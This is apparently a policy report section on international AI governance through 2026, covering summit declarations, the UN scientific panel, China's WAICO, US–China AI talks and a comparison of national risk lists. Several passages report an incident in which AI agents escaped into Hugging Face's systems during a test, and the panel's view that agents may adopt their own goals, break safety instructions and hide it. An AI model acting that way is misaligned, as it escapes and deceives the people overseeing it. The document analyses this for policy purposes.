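More countries endorsed the declaration after the summit closed. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 endorsements on 21 February and 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The official list now has 92: 90 states, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development.

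| Summit | Signatories | US | China | EU | Frontier risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley**, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible catastrophic harm, especially through cyberattack, biotechnology or loss of control |
| **Seoul** (ministers), May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Severe risks from weapons and evasion of oversight, with thresholds to follow |
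| **Paris**, February 2025 | 57 states, the European Commission and others | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing specific |
| **New Delhi**, February 2026 | 90 states, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Three times as many states signed at New Delhi as at Bletchley, partly because Britain had invited only a few dozen countries. The subject had also changed. A country with no AI industry has more to gain from a text about affordable computing than from one about testing models it doesn't build. It might have signed a much firmer promise of help, so the New Delhi text's weaker commitments may not explain the larger number of signatories.

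The United States and Britain are a better test of whether the wording mattered, because they could have signed in both Paris and New Delhi. The Indian text omits market concentration, human rights and the new UN bodies, all of which were in the Paris statement, and adds respect for national sovereignty. These changes probably mattered to the United States. They explain much less about Britain, which had found too little on security in the Paris statement but a year later endorsed one with even less. Britain may have lowered its expectations, or it may have preferred to stay close to Washington both times.

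By 2026, governments had therefore largely stopped using the summits to deal with frontier risk. That work continued in talks between the United States and China, in joint tests by allied safety institutes and, less predictably, at the United Nations.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who do not represent their governments. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, which excludes the danger of AI drawing two armies into a war. The Global Dialogue is a meeting at which all 193 member states can discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners.

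The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel argued that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) cite the report's figure that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle has been doubling roughly every four to seven months. They add that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence.

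The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had planned shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing rules work. After OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems during a test, the panel wrote its first brief about that instead. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, published on 21 September 2026, Bengio says that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the incident.

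The panel offered two explanations for the incident. The simpler one was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better security will help only as long as agents can't plan around it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. One incident, which people managed to stop, cannot establish how often such incidents will happen. Still, seven months after 90 states had endorsed a text without the word "risk" in it, experts appointed by the General Assembly described the danger in stronger terms than the Bletchley signatories had.

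The Global Dialogue has produced less. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need for AI. Most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola, for the European Commission, asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

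The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. Child protection was one of its recurring themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on the main issues. The General Assembly has not authorised any sessions after that, whereas the panel has a three-year mandate.

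### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has supported the UN process while building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later the foreign minister, Wang Yi, hosted the signing of its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

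By November the organisation had 38 founding members. China became the first to ratify the agreement when its legislature voted to do so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China would keep working to make WAICO a functioning body and would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). WAICO had a host city by late 2026 but was not yet fully operating.

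WAICO's stated aim is to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Safety has so far had the least attention of the three, and nothing announced about WAICO suggests that it will test frontier models. Experts and officials were sceptical at a private discussion in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming the speakers. They noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more of an optics exercise than a set of clear commitments. Some thought that China had done more for poorer countries by releasing models that anyone can download. WAICO's membership has since grown by about a third, but it still lacks clear commitments.

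### The American objection

The Trump administration opposes global governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, argued on economic grounds in June 2026 that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and stop treating it mainly as something to restrict. He proposed "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to the next breakthrough, in place of "digital sovereignty", in which countries try to build every layer of the technology at home.

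Helberg was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Thirty-four other countries joined the United States there in a statement on AI and growth, and the EU and Germany were among the group's ten new members. The United States is evidently willing to work with many countries at once if it chooses them and the subject is growth.

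Neither UN body can control American companies, and the panel won't even make recommendations, so the objection overstates their current power. It is harder to dismiss as a prediction, because discussion can lead to norms, and norms to rules. Most votes in the General Assembly belong to countries that build no frontier models and would lose little if development slowed. An American official might reasonably question whether that majority should set the terms.

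### Who should rank the risks

The usual answer is that those countries will bear the harm. Kenya has signed all four summit texts but has no say in how Anthropic or Moonshot AI tests its models, and criminals can use either company's models against a hospital in Nairobi. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the Geneva meeting that AI is "too consequential to be shaped by a few", according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, made a similar point in June when she said that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries. That position could be right even though it suits a government that wants allies against American dominance.

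States without frontier developers may also notice harms that the leading powers rank low. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke in Geneva about deepfakes, the great majority of which are sexual and target women and girls. A government preoccupied with biological weapons could easily postpone action on deepfakes, though the harm is happening now.

However, governments expressed a preference for capacity-building before the Geneva meeting, which suggests that a universal vote might give frontier safety lower priority. The two aims partly overlap, though. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, said in Geneva that countries in the Global South generally lack the means to evaluate AI systems, audit their security and set standards, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report (2026). Teaching a country to test models builds capacity and improves safety with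 the same money, but the donor decides whether to provide that kind of help or cheap chips.

The Center on International Cooperation argues that the UN's legitimacy comes from including everyone, but that this also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that every member will accept. The New Delhi summit supports this view. Small groups can be more specific, and they can handle test results that are too sensitive to circulate among 193 governments. One sensible approach would be for the large forums to debate which harms matter most and for a few capable institutes to do the technical testing.

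The small group formed at Bletchley includes the United States and the EU but not China. It can usefully deepen cooperation among its members, but on its own it can't reduce the risk from a race between the United States and China, which build most frontier models. WAICO has the same limitation because it includes China but not the United States. A universal forum includes both countries, though in July 2026 one of them sent an adviser to talk about growth.

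### What signatures predicted

If signatures were good evidence of priorities, governments that signed should have behaved differently afterwards from those that did not. The plan for risk thresholds is the clearest test because it had a deadline. The governments that signed in Seoul had nine months to develop thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none. By then the United States had a new president, the summit had a different agenda, and no signatory faced consequences for dropping the idea.

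The Paris signatories did better with their own promise to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel, both of which the General Assembly created within seven months. But holding meetings is much easier than limiting an AI model, and UN members had already agreed in 2024 to create both.

Refusals to sign also have a mixed record of predicting later policy. The American refusal in Paris was a good guide to what followed, including the rejection of global governance in 2026. Britain refused on the same day, yet its AI Security Institute continued to test frontier models and examined Kimi K3 jointly with the Americans in July 2026. China's absence from the Seoul statement did not mean it had lost interest in AI risk. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration four months before Helberg's speech, but the two were consistent because the declaration required nothing he objected to.

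A government's signature shows that a text was compatible with its policy when it signed, but the vaguer the text, the less the signature reveals about that policy. The participants in the July discussion expected little from the General Assembly's September session unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when a model that anyone can download causes an incident.

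## The US–China government talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI and parted without an agreement. In Lima that November, the two countries' presidents agreed on one specific point, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official talks then stopped until 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times, promised a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create an incident channel. Most of the evidence for what they agreed comes from the two governments' own statements, which don't always match.

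### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The delegations met for one day, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

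According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China did include some technical agencies in supporting roles, namely its science ministry, industry ministry, planning commission and internet regulator. But Beijing seemed to see the talks, much like earlier talks on climate, as partly a technical discussion and partly a way to steady the whole relationship. The Americans had the narrower purpose of managing the risks of advanced AI.

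The Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks and China's use of AI. The Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips, but American officials had ruled that out before the meeting. Afterwards, American officials said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks.

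Better-matched delegations would probably not have achieved a better result, though they would have had an easier conversation, since diplomats and technology specialists tend to misunderstand each other. China wanted the chip controls lifted, which Washington thought would help a rival in the AI race. The United States wanted a frank discussion of extreme risks, but Beijing saw this as describing the abilities and weaknesses of Chinese models to the government that was trying to slow them down. Neither delegation had brought a smaller request that the other could grant.

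### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Both governments reported that the presidents had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The nuclear statement succeeded largely because neither president had to change a policy, reveal a secret or mention chips. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. China's leaders keep tight control of their nuclear weapons and insist that the party command the army, so they are unlikely to want a machine to launch missiles.

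The two governments also had little reason to cheat, because a state that secretly let a computer decide when to launch would mainly endanger itself. The exception is a state that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they can respond, which is why the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter. A government with the same fear might be tempted to break the Lima promise, and the other side would have trouble finding out.

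The promise covers only the final decision. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch because of that error, the promise has still been kept, since a human made the decision. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and would like the two countries to agree on red lines for its use. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, summarises his view.

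The same article credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement. If so, the talks were less of a failure than they looked. They may well have helped officials see which subjects had some chance of agreement. But the US government had publicly asked for the nuclear promise before the Geneva meeting, so the two governments could have agreed to it in Lima without those talks. Geneva certainly failed to start a regular dialogue, since the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years.

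Relations were poor when the two governments agreed to the Lima statement on AI. Four months earlier, in July 2024, China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Apparently the two sides can still agree on a narrow promise that suits them both when a dispute has stopped a broader negotiation.

### What revived the talks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. Other developers were building models with similar skills, so these abilities were likely to spread.

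This gave each government a reason to talk. The United States had to worry about criminals and terrorists getting a comparable model, perhaps a Chinese one that anyone could download, while China had to worry that the models best able to attack its computer systems were American.

There is some evidence that people on both sides had Mythos in mind. On 13 May, as Trump arrived in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential state think tank, published an essay on US–China relations. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, the essay used Mythos as its example of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing, and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It also argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not name Mythos, but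 the connection was fairly obvious when he described the planned talks as "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors.

Mythos explains the American government's new willingness to talk better than it explains China's. Chinese experts were already willing to talk before Anthropic announced the model. In January, Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for a revival of official talks, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. The American government had spent 2025 warning against excessive regulation, and it was the side that changed its position. A trade truce agreed in late 2025 also helped, since it gave the two presidents a reason to keep meeting.

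Chinese state media and commentators instead say that Washington asked for talks because it feared Beijing was getting ahead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well, because the presidents had agreed to the dialogue two months before the Shanghai conference. American models were also still well ahead in cyberattack capability that summer.

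### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to establish a dialogue between their governments. It gave no details of what the dialogue would cover.

Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment. He said the AI talks could start within four to eight weeks, but China did not officially confirm that timetable. The first talks took place on 20 September, about 18 weeks after the visit.

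Bessent spoke about the spread of powerful models to people outside any government's control. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly. He wanted a "race to the top" on safety and compared precautions to checking a car's brakes before setting off, which would apply as much to a developer's own mistakes as to terrorists. Their positions were compatible, but a dialogue only about terrorists would have left out much of what Xie seemed to have in mind.

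The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, published on 17 May 2026, opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Nearly every Chinese account of the relationship since then has used that phrase. The phrase does not commit either side to anything specific on AI, but it gave officials a heading under which to discuss the subject.

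By July, American officials had chosen Bessent to lead their delegation (Quartz, 2026, citing Reuters). His appointment made the new talks quite unlike those in Geneva. A treasury secretary does not normally deal with the safety of AI models, but Bessent already negotiated with Vice-Premier He Lifeng about trade, and each man had direct access to his president. Putting them in charge of the AI talks solved the problem of mismatched delegations, since both were used to making deals. It also placed AI in the same negotiations as tariffs and soybeans, so either side could trade concessions on AI for something else.

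### Washington, September 2026

In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the coming meeting as the first official talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump's return to office. But when He met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September, the talks were on economic and trade issues, and the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

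Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump had said beforehand that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). At the White House, Xi said that the two countries were able and obliged to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks adds that he wanted each country to develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. Xi did not mention chips in that passage, but he was probably repeating, more politely, China's complaint in Geneva about the export controls.

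Each government published its own list of results. The American one is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes and summarises. The Chinese one is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which puts AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. On AI, they compare as follows:

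| | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
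| **Incidents** | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The wording is so similar that officials must have negotiated it together and then changed the name of the technology. Both lists refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count the New York talks as the first.

The only clear disagreement is over the name. The White House announced that the two countries had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Xinhua at first avoided the new term even when reporting Trump's words. Its account of the September talks has him calling "artificial intelligence" a matter for the future of humanity. In November it attributed "super intelligence" (超级智能) to Trump, while Xi still said "artificial intelligence". Since the American term covers the same systems as the old one, the difference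 need not affect the talks. But it shows that one government may announce as agreed something the other has not adopted, which matters when only one of them reports an agreement.

China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). The American government was more guarded. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, supported dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead in AI.

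### The incident channel

Before the September summit, the United States had proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. ChinaTechNews reports that the proposal also called for greater transparency. The presidents accepted the idea of a channel, but the published texts do not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

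The definition matters more than it may seem to. Three kinds of incident show why:

- **A malfunction that looks like an attack.** An American AI agent goes wrong and starts breaking into Chinese power companies. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, has warned that one side could mistake such a failure for a deliberate attack. Here Washington would badly want to call Beijing, and quickly.
- **An attack by criminals.** A gang uses a Chinese model to shut down American hospitals. The victim finds out first, so the call would go the other way, as a request for help or a complaint. China might answer that it is not responsible for what strangers do with a model that anyone can download.
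- **An escape that stays at home.** The escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems put nobody in China in danger, and a government would find such an incident embarrassing to report. Yet it could teach the other side's developers more than either of the other cases, because they may be training agents in much the same way.

A channel limited to national security threats would cover the malfunction and perhaps the criminals, but probably not the escape. Governments could reasonably start with this narrow version, since they are more likely to use a channel when silence is dangerous for both of them. Its purpose would then be more to prevent war than to make models safer.

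Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link. The two governments agreed to create that link on 20 June 1963, in a document that specified the equipment and the route of the cables, and it was working by 30 August, ten weeks later. By early December 2026, ten weeks had also passed since the Washington summit, but it is safest to regard the AI channel as agreed in principle. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and Chinese coverage of the same speech, in ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"事宜* (2026), describes him as hoping to build it with China. Neither government's published account of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later describes a working channel.

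Even when a communication line works, the other side may not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call. According to the Chinese list, the two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but it might matter just as much in an emergency, because officers would have to decide within minutes whether a strange event was an attack.

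### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations before the third summit in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to exchange ideas on how to keep human judgement in command, and to avoid a "misunderstanding between our two systems".

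An exchange of testing methods would be a modest step, since each country would still test its own models and need not reveal the results. But it would go further than anything discussed in public since Geneva, because officials would have to talk about how to find dangerous abilities. China might be wary of adopting American methods. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, wrote in May that Beijing would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment systems that the United States had designed alone.

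Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November on the sidelines of the APEC summit, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In Xinhua's fuller Chinese readout, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. That readout does not mention a session of the AI Dialogue, the incident channel, model testing or any military understanding.

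Trump told NBC that he and Xi had talked about super intelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day, he said that he opposed strong regulations meant to control super intelligence and would not allow them. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports both statements. BigGo is a news aggregator, and its article, which converts dollars into yen, looks like a translation from Japanese, so the quotations may not be Trump's exact words.

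This is still a change from September, when Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails, but it is a small one because the term is undefined and so excludes nothing. Trump and Xi could truthfully report that they had agreed on minimum guardrails even if Trump meant a voluntary test and Xi meant a government licence.

Some news aggregators went further and reported that the presidents had signed an AI safety pact. The Chinese readout mentions no signing, and the only document it mentions is an action plan that the two sides agreed to draw up for the relationship as a whole. Trump also told an interviewer afterward that he and Xi had not defined their guardrails, which would be odd if they had just signed a safety pact.

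### The understanding on military decisions

The most substantial claim about Shenzhen came a day later, on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes, the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and "no major military operation" should begin without a human.

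These are different promises. Suppose that a drone finds a truck, identifies it as hostile and destroys it without anyone approving the strike. This would break a rule that humans must take part in any military decision, but not a rule that they need only approve major operations, as long as a person had ordered the operation the drone was part of. The narrower reading would be much easier for both armed forces to accept. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every strike.

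China's readout contains only Xi's general remark about keeping AI under human control. The remark is compatible with what Bessent described, and Xi may have said more in private. But it also fits a conversation about civilian AI, and Xi had said nearly the same thing in September without anyone calling it a military agreement. The Lima statement is narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but for now it is the firmer of the two because both governments published it.

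Checking the new understanding would be harder still. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's approval, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight. States also have more reason to break this promise than the one made in Lima, because a machine that doesn't wait for a human can react faster in battle. Bessent argued that competition would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks.

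### Whether the dialogue has met

Both governments had promised another exchange in November. The presidents discussed AI that month, which could loosely count as the promised exchange. A formal session would involve delegations, an agenda and probably a statement afterwards. Neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's remarks to CNBC, as Reuters reported them, mentions such a session or the exchange on testing that Bessent had expected. The dialogue may have met privately, but the public evidence does not establish that it did.

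The AI Dialogue's leadership is also unsettled on the Chinese side. Bessent leads for the United States. He Lifeng is the obvious counterpart, since he led the Chinese team in New York and attended the presidents' meetings in September and November. However, Xinhua described his New York team as a delegation for economic and trade talks, and it named no head for the AI Dialogue in either its list of September results or its Shenzhen readout. If Beijing chose someone from the foreign ministry or the science ministry instead, that would suggest it sees a different purpose for the talks than if it chose He.

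### A useful habit or a ceremony

Supporters of the talks mostly value the contact itself. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said after the September summit that working-level talks and crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports his view but also concludes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Fudan University (2026) was similarly hopeful after the Beijing meeting, arguing that it had made discussion of AI more pragmatic.

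The best evidence for this view is that AI stayed on the agenda through a difficult autumn, when new chip restrictions preceded the Shenzhen summit. In 2024, weapons sales to Taiwan had been enough to stop the talks on nuclear arms control, but in 2026 neither government cancelled the talks on AI.

Sceptics can reply that neither side has reason to cancel a meeting that demands nothing of it. Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, described the September visit as a display of personal diplomacy without big economic breakthroughs. The display continued in Shenzhen, where Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as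 trade, tech disputes linger*. Their personal relationship is a poor foundation for a safety system, which has to work under their successors too.

The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the Beijing summit, found few major new deals and expected the rivalry to continue unchanged. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* argues that the weakness is in the bureaucracies, and that the result will be "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models and follow up on what the presidents say.

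The sceptics have the stronger case on commitments so far, because six months of summits produced no limit on any model and no published definition of an incident. But the value of the talks depends on what kind of race the two countries are in. Friendly meetings cannot change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game, regular talks could help each side to expect restraint from the other. Officials would then have to share information that is not already public, such as how they test a model before release.

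Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects the meeting to cover tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Both topics would leave the presidents less time to discuss AI.

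## A comparison of American and Chinese lists of AI risks

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected in Shenzhen would be easiest if both governments were looking for the same dangers. Their own documents are the best public evidence of which dangers each is looking for. In 2024 Siddiqui and colleagues compared many of these documents and found the two countries closest on ordinary product quality, such as reliability. They were further apart on AI abilities that could help someone build a weapon or let a model escape human control. Both governments have since revised their lists of risks, and China's list now covers those abilities in much more detail.

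### How the study worked

Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, read them all in the original language, and finished their analysis in June. The government documents came from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, and from a report by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. The researchers added papers from AI companies because companies help to write standards and advise officials. They wanted to know what each country tells its own people, so they left out international declarations. This makes the study a useful check on the summit texts.

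They then went through every document line by line and marked each passage about a risk or a way of governing AI. Most of their categories came from AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI laws and policies, but they added one for "dangerous capabilities". This gave them 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of the researchers separately graded how far the countries overlapped on each topic, and settled disagreements by discussion. They used three grades:

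- **Strong:** most or all of the material shows that both countries understand the topic in the same way.
- **Moderate:** the two understandings partly overlap but differ in important ways.
- **Weak:** most of the evidence points to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI itself to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
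| **Moderate** | Poor performance in unusual or hostile conditions; bias and discrimination; systems that are hard to interpret or explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New governance systems; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave; external auditing; licensing and registration |
| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

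Seven of the eight risks reached at least moderate overlap, compared with eight of the 13 ways of governing AI. The United States and China evidently find it easier to describe risks in the same terms than to choose the same ways of governing AI.

The grades show whether the two countries mean the same thing by a risk, but not how much either country worries about it. For example, two governments could define reliability the same way even if neither spent anything on it.

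Reliability is a good example of strong overlap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the ability "to perform as required, without failure", and China's industry ministry uses the word in much the same way. Both countries also want transparency, meaning that users should have information about the system they are dealing with. Chinese rules from 2021 already required online services to explain how they choose what to recommend. Agreement probably comes easily here because users such as hospitals want the same things from a machine in both countries, and neither government has to reveal secrets to endorse these goals.

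### Different meanings under shared words

"Dangerous capabilities" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattack, persuasion and a model's ability to act alone or copy itself. Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on weapons, although American documents mentioned them more often. However, the two countries were testing for different things.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, included hazardous chemicals among the more than 20 items in its safety tests. It listed them under "content security", with gambling and pornography, and later renamed the category to refer to red lines. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for assessing how much a model would add to what an attacker could already do with the internet, and for weighing that against the help the model could give defenders.

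A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A permissive model might correctly tell a tester which two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. A test for forbidden content might count this as a failure, but the warning is printed on the bottle, so an attacker has gained nothing. A strict model might refuse every question that names a poison, but explain why a laboratory procedure went wrong if the user leaves out what the procedure is for. It would pass the content test and could still be a real help to an attacker. To detect this, testers would have to compare beginners who have the model with beginners who have only the internet. If the two governments exchanged only pass-or-fail results, each could easily misread the other's.

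Chinese officials had put more work into the rules on content than into the warning about deceptive and self-copying models. That warning, which Wasil and Durgin quote, comes from a 2024 standard by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The standard called for caution without specifying what that involved, but its rules on content were exact. A company had to suspend a user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. The forbidden content included incitement to overthrow the socialist system, a concern with no counterpart in the American statements that Wasil and Durgin collected.

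Siddiqui and colleagues found that models copying themselves or evading human oversight caused some concern in China but were discussed much more in the United States. There was a similar gap in what the two sides wrote about persuasion, which OpenAI listed as a dangerous ability of models and Chinese documents hardly mentioned. Yet Chinese regulators have long had special rules for algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. They feared what a crowd might do after using a service, which is close to the American worry about what a model might persuade people to do.

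The American and Chinese lists also differed in smaller ways. Both included the problem that nobody can see why a model gives a particular answer, but American documents were more optimistic about fixing it. Both opposed discrimination by race, sex or religion, although the Chinese developer Baichuan admitted that its models might miss biases that matter outside China. American companies had promised to let outsiders test their models, partly because they wanted the testing to be independent. An Alibaba paper recommended outside testers for companies that could not do the testing themselves.

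### How far to trust the grades

Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

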